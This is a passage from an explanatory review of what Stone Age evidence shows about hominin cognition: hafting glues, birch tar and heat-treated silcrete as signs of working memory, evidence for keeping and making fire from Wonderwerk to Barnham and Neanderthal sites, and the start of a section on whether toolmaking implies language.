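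Neither experiment produced a refined late handaxe. Ferar and colleagues did not expect one, since modern learners find these very hard to make even with a teacher, and the late makers added extra stages and tools. Planning explains an assemblage full of such pieces much better than it explains a few crude ones. Even then, the quality of a single handaxe is a poor guide to its maker's ability, because a skilled knapper may often have had no reason to make a refined one. Muller and colleagues, in *The Skills of Handaxe Making*, found that late Acheulean knappers in the southern Levant put very different amounts of skill into their handaxes. They used less skill at the sites hominins kept returning to, where the tools seem to have been for quick everyday jobs.

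## What do glue and heat-treated stone show about working memory?

A person gluing a stone point to a shaft has to watch the fire, judge how thick the glue has become and remember how the parts will fit together. Working memory is the limited capacity to hold and manipulate information during a task. Some archaeologists have argued that Stone Age glue and heat-treated stone show how much working memory their makers had.

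### Baddeley's model and the enhancement proposal

The psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed the best-known model of working memory in 1974. It has a "central executive", which directs attention, and two short-term stores. One store holds words and sounds, which fade within about two seconds unless the person silently repeats them. The other holds images and positions. The model has two stores because people can do a verbal task and a spatial task together better than two tasks of the same kind. Working memory is commonly measured with the reading-span test, in which someone reads a series of sentences and then tries to recall the last word of each. Scores on tests like this correlate strongly with the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

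In *Did a Small but Significant Enhancement in Working-memory Capacity Power the Evolution*, Wynn and Coolidge propose that a modest increase in working-memory capacity was the last step towards the modern mind. They suggest that a single mutation about 100,000 years ago, adding to the effects of many other genes, could have caused it. Fossil skulls would not show such a change, so Wynn and Coolidge look for activities that nobody could have carried out without it. This rules out most archaeological finds and leaves a short list of activities, because in their view people can gather food, make tools and use fire by practised routine.

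| Evidence | What Wynn and Coolidge think it required | Earliest case that meets their strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Traps and similar "facilities" | Acting at a distance; planning as a group for contingencies | About 10,000 years ago |
| Calculating devices | Reasoning by analogy; following set procedures | About 14,000 years ago |
| Weapons built for reliability, such as harpoons | Acting at a distance | About 17,000 years ago |
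| Storage | Acting for a later date; resisting impulses | About 20,000 years ago |
| Managed hunting of reindeer | Planning as a group; resisting impulses | About 20,000 years ago |
| Settling oceanic islands | Planning as a group for contingencies | About 28,000 years ago |

A trap, for example, catches an animal while the trapper is away, so the trapper has to imagine what will happen and prepare for it.

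Wynn and Coolidge have also used hafted tools and a figurine as evidence. The figurine, from Hohlenstein-Stadel in Germany, is an ivory person with a lion's head, carved about 40,000 years ago. They argue that its carver had to hold the ideas of a person and an animal in attention at the same time. Villa and Roebroeks (2014) report in *Neandertal Demise* that Wynn and Coolidge date complex hafting to about 70,000 years ago in South Africa. Including glue would therefore move the earliest date in the table back by about 40,000 years.

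### One name for several abilities

Beaman (2010), in *Working memory and working attention*, distinguishes three ways psychologists use the term "working memory". In Baddeley's model, it is a set of stores for particular kinds of material. George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, who introduced the phrase in 1960, meant whatever keeps a plan available while a person carries it out, and they allowed that this might be a sheet of paper. Other psychologists mean the control of attention, which keeps a person on task despite distraction.

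Some parts of working memory are poor candidates for what made the human mind modern. Chimpanzees have beaten college students at recalling where digits appeared, and like people, they can take in about four items at a glance. Patients with a damaged store for speech sounds have only subtle trouble understanding sentences. Beaman regards the control of attention as a more serious candidate. But tests of it measure differences between living people, which may reveal little about a capacity they all share.

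Like a sheet of paper, a toolmaker's materials can reduce how much they have to keep in mind, which makes it harder for archaeologists to infer working memory from artifacts. A maker can see from a half-finished tool what remains to be done, and ingredients laid out beside a fire can remind them of the recipe. Anyone arguing from glue to working memory has to specify which kind of working memory making the glue required, and explain why the maker could not have relied on the materials for part of what they needed to remember.

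### The glues of Sibudu

Sibudu is a rock shelter near the Indian Ocean coast of South Africa. Some of its stone blades, about 70,000 years old, carry traces of plant gum and red ochre on the edges that once joined a handle. In 2009 Lyn Wadley, Tamaryn Hodgskiss and Michael Grant reported making such glues themselves. They mixed acacia gum with powdered ochre and dried the joints beside wood fires. The ochre made the glue less acidic and easier to work, and helped it dry. The team concluded that some of the steps required multitasking and abstract thought.

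Wadley, in *Complex cognition required for compound adhesive manufacture in the Middle Stone Age*, explains why practice would not have been enough: "No rehearsals or recipes guarantee success". Glue-makers must keep switching attention between controlling the fire, measuring the ingredients and assembling the tool. Wadley (2010), in *Compound‐Adhesive Manufacture as a Behavioral Proxy for Complex Cognition*, also argues that people needed mental rotation, which implies an advanced working memory, to arrange the small stone segments they glued into handles at various angles. Wadley later told the Mail & Guardian (2014) more generally that such technologies "cannot be performed without modern cognitive attributes".

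Laboratory tests have weakened the part of the argument that concerns ochre. Zipkin and colleagues (2014), in *An Experimental Study of Hafting Adhesives*, broke glued joints and found that finely ground quartz toughened acacia glue about as well as ochre did. Kozowyk, Langejans and Poulis (2016), in *Lap Shear and Impact Testing of Ochre and Beeswax*, found that additives improved glues made from pine rosin, but that pure acacia gum was stronger than any of the mixtures. Ochre may still have helped in damp weather or made the glue easier to handle. But some tools at Sibudu carry only gum or resin, and the small quartz ones generally lack ochre, according to Wadley and colleagues (2015) in *Traditional Glue, Adhesive and Poison Used for Composite Weapons by Ju/’hoan San*. An archaeologist therefore can't assume that the makers added ochre because they understood what it did to the glue.

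The argument from multitasking is weak for a different reason: glue-makers have to adjust to varying ingredients, but they may do so through practised skill. In *Bridging theory and bow hunting*, Coolidge, Haidle and colleagues (2016) list quick switching to alternative solutions among the marks of ordinary expertise, along with the ability to turn to another task without losing information. They think such expertise is ancient and draws mainly on long-term memory. A glue-maker who had made hundreds of batches might recognise that a mixture was too wet and add more powder with little thought. Wadley's team showed that the work demands attention from modern people reconstructing it, which is weaker evidence about people who grew up with it.

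An even easier substitute for mental rotation is to turn the stone by hand and look at it. In 1994 the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that Tetris players often rotate pieces on the screen to avoid rotating them mentally.

Compound glue is also a doubtful sign of specifically modern thought, because Neanderthals probably made it too. *Ochre-based compound adhesives at the Mousterian type-site document complex cognition* (2024) describes stone tools from Le Moustier in France with traces of bitumen and ochre. The mixture contained so much ochre that it would have been a poor glue for attaching handles, but it was a good material for a grip moulded onto the tool. The glues at Sibudu are evidence of an enhanced working memory only if compound adhesives require one, and in that case the toolmakers at Le Moustier had one too.

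### Tar from birch bark

To make glue from a birch tree, someone has to heat the bark until it gives off tar, because the tree does not ooze anything sticky. *A new method for birch tar making* (Koch and Schmidt 2022) counts five known pieces of Neanderthal birch tar, from Italy, Germany and the Netherlands. The Italian pieces, from Campitello, may be almost 200,000 years old, which would make them far older than any known glue made by *Homo sapiens*.

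Because bark burns in the open air, archaeologists assumed that tar-makers had to shut out oxygen and keep the temperature between about 340 and 400 degrees Celsius. Villa and Roebroeks relied on this assumption when they used the tar as evidence against the idea that Neanderthals had only simple, natural glues.

In 2017 Paul Kozowyk and colleagues tried three methods that need no pottery:

- **Ash mound:** a roll of bark lies under hot ash and embers.
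- **Pit roll:** the roll stands in a small hole with embers on top, and tar drips into a cup at the bottom.
- **Raised structure:** the roll sits on a screen of twigs above a buried cup, under a mud dome, and a fire burns around the dome for hours.

All three methods produced usable tar without precise temperature control, so making tar doesn't require it. But each method still kept most of the air away from the bark.

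Two years later Patrick Schmidt and colleagues showed that even this was unnecessary. They burned birch bark next to upright stones, let the smoke condense on the surface and scraped off the tar. Three hours of work, including collecting the bark, gave a usable amount. The tar contained the chemical markers of archaeological tar and was strong enough to hold a stone tool in its handle. Birch bark is a natural tinder, so a campfire beside the right stone could produce tar by accident. Until then, archaeologists had inferred a sealed chamber from the tar, and the maker's abilities from the chamber, but the experiment showed that the tar could be made without one.

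Critics accepted that this condensation method worked but doubted that Neanderthals relied on it, because it yields little tar for the bark and time it uses. Matthias Blessing and Schmidt responded in 2021 by using three stones at once, which produced tar faster. Kozowyk, Fajardo and Langejans (2023) then argued in *Scaling Palaeolithic tar production processes exponentially increases behavioural complexity* that managing three stones is far more complicated than managing one. The debate was about which method would have been sensible for Neanderthals, so it could not establish which one they used.

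In *Production method of the Königsaue birch tar documents cumulative culture in Neanderthals* (2023), Schmidt, Koch and colleagues examined the tar itself for evidence of how it was made. They made 61 batches by five methods, 31 above ground and 30 below, and compared them with two lumps from Königsaue in Germany that are between 45,000 and 80,000 years old. The most useful marker was suberin, a polymer in birch bark. Little of it travels with the smoke, so tar that condenses on stone contains almost none, whereas tar that drips from heated bark carries some with it. Under infrared light, all 30 underground batches gave a clear suberin signal, while the signal from the 31 above-ground batches was very weak or absent. Both Königsaue lumps showed the signal, and Schmidt and colleagues rule out burial as the cause because suberin forms in bark, not in soil.

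There were no exceptions in 31 batches, so probably less than 10 per cent of tar made above ground has a clear suberin signal. Each lump is therefore roughly ten times as likely to contain suberin if its maker worked underground than above ground. But one team made all the batches, and other people using other bark might get less consistent results.

Other chemical markers are harder to use. Kozowyk, Baron and Langejans (2023), in *Identifying Palaeolithic birch tar production techniques*, analysed the compounds in eight experimental tars and found that markers developed for tar made in pots could not reliably separate the Stone Age methods. One raised-structure tar resembled the ash-mound tar more than the other raised-structure tar. Chasan, Baron and colleagues (2024), in *Complicating the debate*, extended the work to 29 tars. They could tentatively recognise tar made by condensation or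 in an ash mound, but the two pit methods left no consistent signature, and the technique needs exceptionally well-preserved samples. Neither study measured intact suberin, so their results do not contradict the infrared evidence, but they leave the case for an underground method at Königsaue resting largely on one marker.

The Königsaue study supports a different conclusion from the one archaeologists first drew from tar. Schmidt and colleagues argue that Neanderthals are unlikely to have invented the method in one go, because nobody can watch or correct what happens inside a buried roll of bark. They conclude that Neanderthals must have improved on something simpler and taught one another the procedure, a process they call cumulative culture. This argument is about learning across generations and has little to do with the working memory of any one tar-maker. Someone who has sealed bark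 underground mostly has to tend the fire and wait. Collecting tar from a hot stone requires repeatedly relighting the bark and scraping at the right moment, so the technically simpler method may well demand more attention.

Recent work has looked at other plants and other uses for tar. In 2024 Juan Ochando and colleagues described a pit about 60,000 years old in Vanguard Cave, Gibraltar, which they interpret as a Neanderthal structure for making tar from rockrose. Siemssen, Oludare and colleagues (2026), in *Antibacterial properties of experimentally produced birch tar and its medicinal affordances*, tested six samples of birch tar on bacteria. Five had a weak to moderate effect on *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infected wounds, and none affected *E. coli*. The method of production made no clear difference. If Neanderthals also put tar on wounds, the small yield of the condensation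 method is a weaker argument against their having used it, since a dressing might need less tar than a handle. However, the known pieces of tar all seem to come from tools.

The assumption that making tar requires oxygen-free conditions persists even though an experiment refuted it. *Neandertal Cold Adaptation*, a 2025 review, still presents the argument that tar therefore implies a sophisticated knowledge of fire, although it calls the argument controversial.

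### Silcrete in the embers

Silcrete is a hard rock that forms when silica cements soil or sand. Heating makes it easier to flake, and the scars left by later flaking are smoother and glossier. In 2009 Kyle Brown and colleagues reported that people at Pinnacle Point, on the southern coast of South Africa, were regularly heating silcrete by about 72,000 years ago, and perhaps much earlier. They measured the gloss of the flake scars and looked for magnetic and luminescence signals that heating leaves in stone. These tests are good evidence that somebody heated the stone, but they do not show how.

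In their own trials, Brown's team buried silcrete in sand beneath a fire and warmed it slowly, a reasonable precaution because flint can shatter if its water turns to steam too quickly. The procedure takes patience, fuel and a good sense of temperature, and the team inferred that the people who originally heated the stone must have had advanced cognitive abilities.

Schmidt, who also led the tar experiments, and other colleagues reported in 2013 that South African silcrete tolerates much faster heating than flint because its water can escape more easily. Pieces of a suitable size could go straight into the embers of an ordinary fire. In 2015 the group identified a black film on artifacts from Diepkloof Rock Shelter as tar containing tiny fragments of charcoal. The film had formed where the silcrete touched the hot embers of green wood, which shows that people at Diepkloof did heat the stone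 directly in embers.

At Klipdrift Shelter, another South African site, Anne Delagnes and colleagues found in 2016 that knappers had kept working pieces that had cracked in the fire. A failed heating evidently did little harm, so the knappers had less reason to control the temperature carefully.

The mistake was to assume that ancient people used the method that worked for modern experimenters. In 2014, Wadley and Linda Prinsloo still argued, based on their own heating experiments, that successful treatment required reasoning by analogy. People had to notice that heat improved the stone, and to heat it before they needed the flakes, but neither required keeping many things in mind at once.

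### Counting steps

If the production sequence is known, researchers can try to measure how demanding it was by counting its parts. Haidle's "cognigrams" are a careful version of this. These diagrams set out an activity phase by phase, showing the problem the maker is trying to solve, the smaller problems along the way and the objects the maker is attending to. They show how long the route is from a need to its satisfaction.

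Estimates of working memory depend on how the analyst divides up the activity. In Haidle's cognigrams, a chimpanzee fishing for termites with a set of tools and a hominin cutting meat with an Oldowan flake each have one main goal and three subproblems, spread over seven phases. Beaman rewrote the two activities as if-then rules, such as "if there is no cutting tool, set a goal to make one", and counted the goals that had to stay active together. The chimpanzee never needed more than three, while the hominin needed at least four before striking the first blow. On this analysis, stone tools took more memory than the cognigrams suggest, but possibly less planning, because the maker follows each rule in response to what they can see.

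Coolidge and colleagues, who include Haidle, warn that the number of steps "cannot be a direct measure of anything cognitive". Their example is the bow and arrow, which takes an enormous number of steps to make. They break the work into modules, such as bending the stave or fitting the string, and argue that a person can learn each one by repetition, with the end of one step prompting the next. They suspect that even *Homo heidelbergensis*, an earlier species, could have learned most of the modules. They argue for a more modern mind because the maker has to keep the bow and the arrow matched to each other across long gaps in the work. This demand depends on how the steps are related, and a much shorter procedure could also make it.

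Petri nets, diagrams that computer scientists use to model software and business processes, include such relations. They link each event, such as lighting the bark, to the conditions it needs or produces. Fajardo, Kozowyk and Langejans (2023), in *Measuring ancient technological complexity and its cognitive implications using Petri nets*, modelled three ways of making birch tar and scored them on three measures.

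| Method | Density (how interconnected events and conditions are) | Extended cyclomatic score (how many routes lead to the product) | Structuredness (how hard the process is to understand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condensation on one stone | 0.082 | 13 | 38 |
| Pit roll | 0.076 | 31 | 102 |
| Raised structure | 0.043 | 38 | 132 |

Condensation scores lowest on two measures but highest on density, which Fajardo and colleagues use as a proxy for how much information the maker has to process at once. Density is the number of links divided by the greatest number possible, and that maximum grows much faster than the length of the process. All three models have between 2.1 and 2.3 links per event, so the raised structure has a low density mainly because it is a longer process. The length of a process is weak evidence of how much its maker had to attend to at any moment.

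The extended cyclomatic score has a similar problem. It equals the number of possible moves between states of the process, minus the number of states, plus the number of groups of states within which the process can go back and forth. Condensation on one stone scores 16 − 13 + 10 = 13. For three stones at once, Kozowyk and colleagues get 1,962 − 530 + 143 = 1,575, far above the average of 170 for a sample of 262 modern processes. They suggest that the larger operation may have required more self-control or more cooperation.

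The jump comes from counting combinations. If each stone can be in eight conditions, three stones can be in 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations of conditions. A person tending them does not have to consider each combination separately, because the same few rules apply to each stone: relight the bark if it has gone out, and scrape if there is enough tar. Tending three stones is therefore more work than tending one, but not 64 times more, as the number of combinations is.

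Schmidt and Tennie (2024) object in *Problems with two recent Petri net analyses of Neanderthal adhesive technology* that the analyst decides what counts as an event. The published models include "bark extinguishes" and could also have included flattening the ground or turning the stone to suit the wind. They also compare the score with practical experience, in which two people trying the three-stone method for the first time succeeded immediately and letting a flame go out did no harm.

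In *Reply to*, Fajardo, Kozowyk and Langejans (2024) say that their nets model causes in the whole system, not a series of human actions, and that changing the level of detail did not affect their conclusions. They add that they never thought any of the methods was beyond a Neanderthal. These points are fair, but even a consistent measure of the system does not measure the person operating it. The videos of the tar-making experiments are more relevant to working memory. The researchers noticed that the operator switched tasks about every five seconds with three stones and about every nine seconds with one.

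The videos show how a modern adult made tar, but that person had plenty of working memory and was free to use it. To find out how much working memory the task needs, experimenters could ask volunteers to make tar while remembering a list of numbers, a standard way of occupying working memory. If they still produced usable tar, the method would need less working memory than the videos suggest.

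## What does the use of fire show?

People needed fire to make tar and to heat stone for knapping. Archaeologists also treat the use of fire itself as evidence of foresight, self-control and the ability to cooperate. But a patch of burnt ground may come from people who could light a fire, from people who could only keep one going, or from lightning.

### Using, keeping and making fire

*Minds on Fire* (Lombard and Gärdenfors, 2023) adopts Frances Burton's distinction between the abilities to use natural fire, to control and maintain it, and to make it. Many animals can use natural fire. Hawks, for example, catch small animals that a wildfire has disturbed (Gowlett, 2016, *The discovery of fire by humans*).

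*Who Started the First Fire?*, a SAPIENS article by the archaeologists Harold Dibble and Dennis Sandgathe, describes how the primatologist Jill Pruetz watched West African savanna chimpanzees follow a wildfire from a few metres away and then forage on the burnt ground. In 2010, Pruetz and Thomas LaDuke had reported that chimpanzees at Fongoli in Senegal stayed calm during two encounters with wildfires and moved in anticipation of where the flames would go. Two encounters are not many, and a few learned rules about wind and smoke might explain what the animals did. Even if these chimpanzees can predict a fire's path, they do not feed, contain or carry fire. A hominin that foraged on burnt ground therefore need not have controlled fire, or understood it any better than a chimpanzee does.

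Keeping a fire is harder, and in 2013 the anthropologist Terrence Twomey tried to work out the minimum abilities it takes. Twomey thought *Homo erectus* probably took fire from natural sources and could not simply light another if it went out. According to Live Science, Twomey argued that fire-keepers had to gather wood days before they needed it and protect the flames when a storm was coming. Cooks had to resist eating the food raw, and anyone who left to fetch wood had to rely on the others not to steal the food or the fire. Twomey's *How domesticating fire facilitated the evolution of human cooperation* (2014) adds an argument about free riders, who enjoy the warmth without doing any of the work. Keeping a fire alone takes a lot of effort, so individuals who shared the work and limited free riding would have had fire more regularly and been more likely to survive and reproduce.

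All of this may have simpler explanations. Someone who picks up dead wood on every walk home, and adds a piece whenever the flames get low, can keep a fire going by habit without picturing a cold night ahead. Apes may also be able to wait for food to cook. In 2015 the psychologists Felix Warneken and Alexandra Rosati reported that many of their chimpanzees gave up a slice of raw sweet potato, which they could have eaten at once, to get it back cooked. The temptation to steal applies mainly to food and firewood, since lighting one fire from another takes nothing from the owner.

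These doubts matter less the longer the fire had to last. Habit might be enough to keep a fire going for an evening, but a group that kept one alive through a rainy season must have had some way of storing dry wood and taking turns watching the fire. Twomey's argument is much stronger in that case. Ian Tattersall, an anthropologist at the American Museum of Natural History, agreed that domesticating fire takes more than an ape's intelligence, but objected that nobody really knows when its use became routine.

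Lombard and Gärdenfors think that making fire takes more complex thought than keeping it, because the fire-maker has to find the right tools and materials beforehand. One method is to strike flint against pyrite to produce sparks. A learner could pick up the striking by watching, since it resembles knapping. The hardest part is nursing a spark into an ember and then a flame. But people who can relight a fire don't have to keep it burning, so they need less day-to-day vigilance than people who can't. Although making fire takes more knowledge, fire-makers didn't necessarily need more foresight or self-control than fire-keepers.

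### Telling a hearth from a wildfire

A well-preserved hearth has reddened earth at the bottom, black char above it and grey ash on top. *Home Is Where the Hearth Is* calls a structured hearth the least ambiguous sign of habitual, controlled fire, and dates the earliest example, at Qesem Cave in Israel, to about 400,000 years ago. At more exposed sites, wind and rain often remove the char and ash. A patch of red earth may remain, but iron in damp soil can redden without heat, and a tree stump that smoulders after a wildfire can bake a small patch of ground. At Chesowanja in Kenya, about 1.5 million years old, the burnt material is a few large lumps of baked clay among stone tools and bones. *The discovery of fire by humans* acknowledges that the lumps could have come from a natural fire nearby.

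Investigators therefore combine several tests. In micromorphology, they cut a slice of sediment thin enough for light to pass through and examine it under a microscope, which often shows whether ash formed on the spot or washed in. To estimate temperature, they shine infrared light on clay or bone. Heating changes which wavelengths the material absorbs, so they can compare its absorption with that of samples they have heated themselves. These methods can reveal burning that is invisible to the naked eye, as *Hidden signatures of early fire at Evron Quarry (1.0 to 0.8 Mya)* (Stepka, Azuri and colleagues, 2022) showed at a site in Israel. But wildfires can also get hot enough to alter clay and bone, so investigators map where the burnt pieces lie. A wildfire usually burns across a wide surface, while people tend to light fires in a few chosen spots.

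Zhoukoudian, a cave site near Beijing, is the best-known case of investigators trusting appearances. Excavators in the 1920s and 1930s found stone tools, burnt bones and *Homo erectus* fossils there, along with dark bands and thick layers that looked like ash, and for decades textbooks described hearths. In 1998 Steve Weiner, Paul Goldberg and colleagues reported on new samples. Wood ash contains tiny silica-rich particles that survive after the rest has dissolved, and the team found none. The supposed ash was largely silt that had settled naturally, much of it in water. The team concluded that no direct evidence showed anything had burned on the spot, but they did not rule out that hominins had used fire, because some of the bones were burnt and lay in the same layers as tools.

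Chinese archaeologists began new excavations in 2009. In 2017 Xing Gao and colleagues reported burnt bones and reddened sediment from Layer 4, some of it heated to more than 700 degrees Celsius, and argued that hominins had kept fires there. Layer 4 is several hundred thousand years younger than the oldest of the supposed hearths, so these finds do not show that the oldest ones were real hearths.

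### Wonderwerk and Gesher Benot Ya'aqov

In 2012 Francesco Berna and colleagues reported wood ash, burnt bone, heated sediment and heat-fractured stone from a layer about a million years old at Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa. Wildfire is an unlikely explanation, because the excavated area was about 30 metres from the entrance at the time. An earlier excavator, Peter Beaumont, had identified a white deposit lower down as a hearth, but microscopic analysis of the sediment showed that it was unrelated to burning.

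Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, extended the record of fire there to a deeper layer, between 1.07 and 1.79 million years old. They tested the bones of small mammals that owls had eaten. An infrared test showed that all 32 white or grey bones from the deeper layer were burnt, as did a second test, in which burnt bone glows red through a filter under blue light. Colour alone was not reliable evidence of burning, since the infrared test confirmed it in only 52 of 80 black or brown bones from the million-year-old layer. The rest may have been stained by manganese, or have burned below about 537 degrees, which is too cool for the test to detect.

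Somebody probably carried fire deep into the cave, which nobody has seen a chimpanzee do, but whether anybody tended it is less clear. Owl pellets full of fur and feathers covered the floor, and Marin-Monfort and colleagues point out that these would have helped a fire spread or last. A single burning branch might have set much of the floor alight. The team found no evidence of cooking, so the site doesn't support Twomey's argument about restraint. The two layers show that burning happened more than once, but they are tens of thousands of years apart, so they don't establish a habit.

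Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, the Israeli site with the Acheulean cleavers, has better evidence of fire-keeping. In 2004 Naama Goren-Inbar and colleagues reported burnt seeds, wood and tiny pieces of flint from deposits about 790,000 years old. Observatory's *What Were the Earliest Methods of Firemaking and Where Did They Appear?* explains that the burnt material lay in distinct clusters, whereas a wildfire should have left a wider scatter. No hearth survives, and the excavators call the clusters "phantom hearths". Nira Alperson-Afil argued in 2008 that fire recurred so persistently through the site's layers that these hominins must have been able to make it. The repeated clusters are good evidence that they kept fires in chosen places, but if lightning often started fires nearby, they could have kept collecting fire without knowing how to make it.

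In 2022 Irit Zohar and colleagues reported that carp teeth from the site had been exposed to moderate heat, below 500 degrees, and interpreted them as the remains of cooked fish. If they are right, someone at the site waited to eat the fish until it was cooked.

### Pyrite at Barnham

*Earliest evidence of making fire* (Davis, Hatch and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that people lit fires themselves at Barnham, a disused clay pit in Suffolk, England. The ancient land surface there dates from a warm period more than 400,000 years ago. The team found a patch of reddened clay about 55 by 30 centimetres, with four heat-shattered handaxes nearby, and tested the sediment in four ways.

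| Test | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Micromorphology | Red iron oxide spread evenly through the clay | Heat reddened the clay where it lay |
| Infrared light | Five of nine samples showed heating, the hottest above 750 °C | A fire and not just rusty soil |
| Magnetism | Closest match in the laboratory: at least 12 heatings of four hours each, at 400 or 600 °C | Repeated fires in one place |
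| Chemical residues of burning | Heavy compounds outweighed light ones only in the reddened clay | Wood burning on the spot, since light compounds drift in from distant fires |

The magnetic result matters most, because a burning stump would not normally heat the same spot a dozen times. But the signal was much weaker in the ancient clay than in the laboratory samples. Davis and colleagues suggest that this is because unheated clay had washed in, and they do not estimate the number of fires. In the *Peer Review File* (2025) for the paper, the referee Susan Mentzer warned that a little unheated clay can make heated clay look unheated in the infrared test. Such mixing would hide signs of heating rather than create them, so it does little to weaken the case for a hearth.

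The case for fire-making depends on two small fragments of pyrite, both now turned to iron oxide. One came from an area about 45 metres from the hearth, where there was a lot of heated flint. The other came from the surface of the ancient soil in a third area, and may not have been in its original position. Davis and colleagues argue that somebody brought the pyrite from elsewhere. Studies of the region's gravels had identified more than 121,000 stones, over 33,000 of them from around Barnham, and none was pyrite. The only source that the local geological surveys mention is 12 kilometres away.

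None of the 33,000 stones was pyrite, so at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, pyrite made up no more than about one stone in 11,000. But pyrite decays when exposed to air and moisture, so there may have been more for hominins to find than these counts suggest. Mentzer also doubted that rivers would carry such dense material far enough for it to turn up in their gravels.

Even if hominins carried the pyrite to Barnham, they may not have wanted it for sparks. Fresh pyrite has a brassy shine, and they may have picked it up out of curiosity. The fragments have no visible wear from striking, and the team found no flint with clear marks from being struck against pyrite. Another referee, Ségolène Vandevelde, found the case for fire-making strong but noted that people can also keep a fire going for a long time. She asked the team to replace "indicates" with "strongly suggests", and the published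 paper has "strongly indicates".

Pyrite next to burnt flint would be strong evidence of fire-making if people who could not make fire rarely left pyrite behind. Archaeologists could check this by counting pyrite finds at sites of similar age that have no trace of fire. For now, fire-making is a good explanation of the two pyrite fragments, but the evidence that somebody kept a fire at Barnham is much stronger.

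### Neanderthals in the cold

Between 2000 and 2010, Dibble, Sandgathe and colleagues excavated two Neanderthal caves in southwest France, Pech de l'Azé IV and Roc de Marsal. The lower layers, from a warm period, contained many traces of fire, including dozens of intact hearths at Roc de Marsal. The upper layers date from a colder period, between 70,000 and 40,000 years ago, and almost none of the thousands of tools and bones in them were burnt. Dibble and Sandgathe point out in SAPIENS that wind and water can remove ash, but cannot remove burnt objects and leave the unburnt ones behind. Neanderthals also had fuel, since they had burned bone at Pech de l'Azé IV and bone was plentiful in both periods. Lightning is less common in cold climates, so Dibble and Sandgathe inferred that these Neanderthals collected fire from the landscape and could not make their own.

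The unburnt tools are good evidence that people seldom had fires in these caves during the cold period. To infer that they could not make fire, we have to rule out other reasons for going without it. Perhaps groups stayed only briefly, or came in summer. Wood was also scarcer in the cold, and burning bone instead still takes some wood to get it started. Sandgathe's group has since found less burning in cold periods at several other Neanderthal sites, some of them in Spain, Germany and the Czech Republic. This makes it less likely that the pattern is an accident of these particular caves, but scarce wood could explain the wider pattern too.

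Andrew Sorensen, an archaeologist at Leiden, objected that wildfires would still have occurred in cold periods, so people who depended on them should not have lost fire altogether. In *Use it or lose it* (2025), Arinyo i Prats, Sandgathe and colleagues responded with a model of how a group might forget how to use wildfire. In the model, the number of experts shrinks exponentially while nobody practises, and recovers fully whenever the group uses a wildfire again. If the number falls below one, the group has lost the skill. If it halved every five years, for example, eight experts would keep the skill through a gap of 15 years between wildfires, and 16 experts through a gap of 20. Doubling the number of experts adds only five years, which helps to explain why this number mattered least in the model. The irregularity of wildfires mattered most, because a single very long gap is enough to lose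 the skill.

Arinyo i Prats and colleagues found that, for most of the values they tried in their model, a group was more likely to lose the skill than to keep it. But they assumed that the group could not make fire or get it from neighbours. The model makes it plausible that Neanderthals who relied on wildfire could have lost the use of fire, but it is not evidence that Neanderthals relied on wildfire.

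Sorensen, Claud and Soressi (2018), in *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis*, looked for the tools that fire-makers would have used. They identified dozens of handaxes, about 50,000 years old, from French sites with patches of C-shaped dents, polish and fine scratches. The scratches ran roughly along the length of the tool, which is hard to explain as soil damage. They produced similar marks by striking pyrite against replica handaxes, and compared these with marks from other hard minerals. They saw no pyrite residue on the ancient tools, though pyrite would rarely survive that long. The least certain step is identifying the mineral from the wear, which they accept can be difficult. A test in which analysts did not know which mineral had made each mark would show how reliably they can identify it.

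If the identification is right, some Neanderthals could make fire, even though many layers elsewhere have no trace of it, but this doesn't show that all of them could. One of the handaxe sites, Pech de l'Azé I, belongs to the same group of caves as Pech de l'Azé IV, and its handaxes date from the cold period when fire was rare there. The people who used these caves may have known how to make fire but seldom done so, or one group may have had a skill that another lacked. According to Hawks, in *Did humans colonize the northern latitudes without fire?*, Wil Roebroeks and Paola Villa concluded in a 2011 review of European sites that Neanderthals controlled fire essentially as well as the modern humans who came after them.

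Even if some Neanderthals could not make fire, that would be weak evidence about their intelligence. Arinyo i Prats and colleagues cite a survey of 93 recent hunter-gatherer groups, several of which did not know how to make fire. The Onges of the Andaman Islands and the Yuquí of Bolivia collected natural fire and kept it burning as long as they could, and anyone whose fire went out borrowed a burning stick from a neighbour. The Sirionó, also of Bolivia, said they had once known how to make fire by friction. When all their fires went out, they raided nearby settlements to get fire.

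## Do tools show that their makers had language?

Anthropologists know that the Sirionó once made fire because the Sirionó told them. Archaeologists can't ask extinct hominins whether they had language, and the oldest writing is little more than 5,000 years old, so they have to infer earlier language from other evidence, mostly stone tools. Their estimates of when language began range from nearly two million years ago to about 50,000 years ago.

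Researchers disagree about whether tools show that their makers had language, partly because they disagree about what counts as language. A human language has words, which stand for things by convention, and a grammar, which combines words into sentences. Barham and Everett (2021), in *Semiotics and the origin of language in the Lower Palaeolithic*, define language as communication based on symbols, and argue that *Homo erectus* had it at least a million years ago. Linguists who think grammar is the essential part would not call a few hundred words with hardly any grammar a language. Language does not require speech, since sign languages have words and grammar but no sound.

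The three main arguments that toolmakers had language are that knapping a tool and forming a sentence both involve nested steps, that toolmaking engages parts of the brain also used for language, and that some techniques are too hard to learn without words. A fourth argument is based on stone tools found on islands that hominins could reach only by sea.

### Nested actions and nested sentences

In the 1970s the psychologist Patricia Greenfield and her colleagues watched young children fit cups inside one another. Toya and Hashimoto (2018), in *Recursive Combination Has Adaptability in Diversifiability of Production and Material Culture*, describe two of the children's strategies. In the "pot" strategy, the child puts one cup after another into a cup that stays still. In the "sub-assembly" strategy, the child puts a small cup into a medium one, then moves the pair into the large cup as a unit.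 Children master the second strategy later, at about the age when they start to build sentences in a similar way, joining "red" to "ball" and then using the pair with a verb. Greenfield called the rules behind such sequences a grammar of action.

The archaeologist Dietrich Stout has analyzed stone toolmaking using tree diagrams like the ones linguists draw for sentences. To thin a late Acheulean handaxe, its maker has to remove a particular flake, and may first have to strengthen the edge where the hammer will land. The smaller task is part of the larger one, as a phrase is part of a sentence. In a recent review, *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, Key (2026) reports that Stout's team found more complex action grammars in late Acheulean toolmaking than in Oldowan flaking. Key thinks it feasible that toolmaking and language evolved together.

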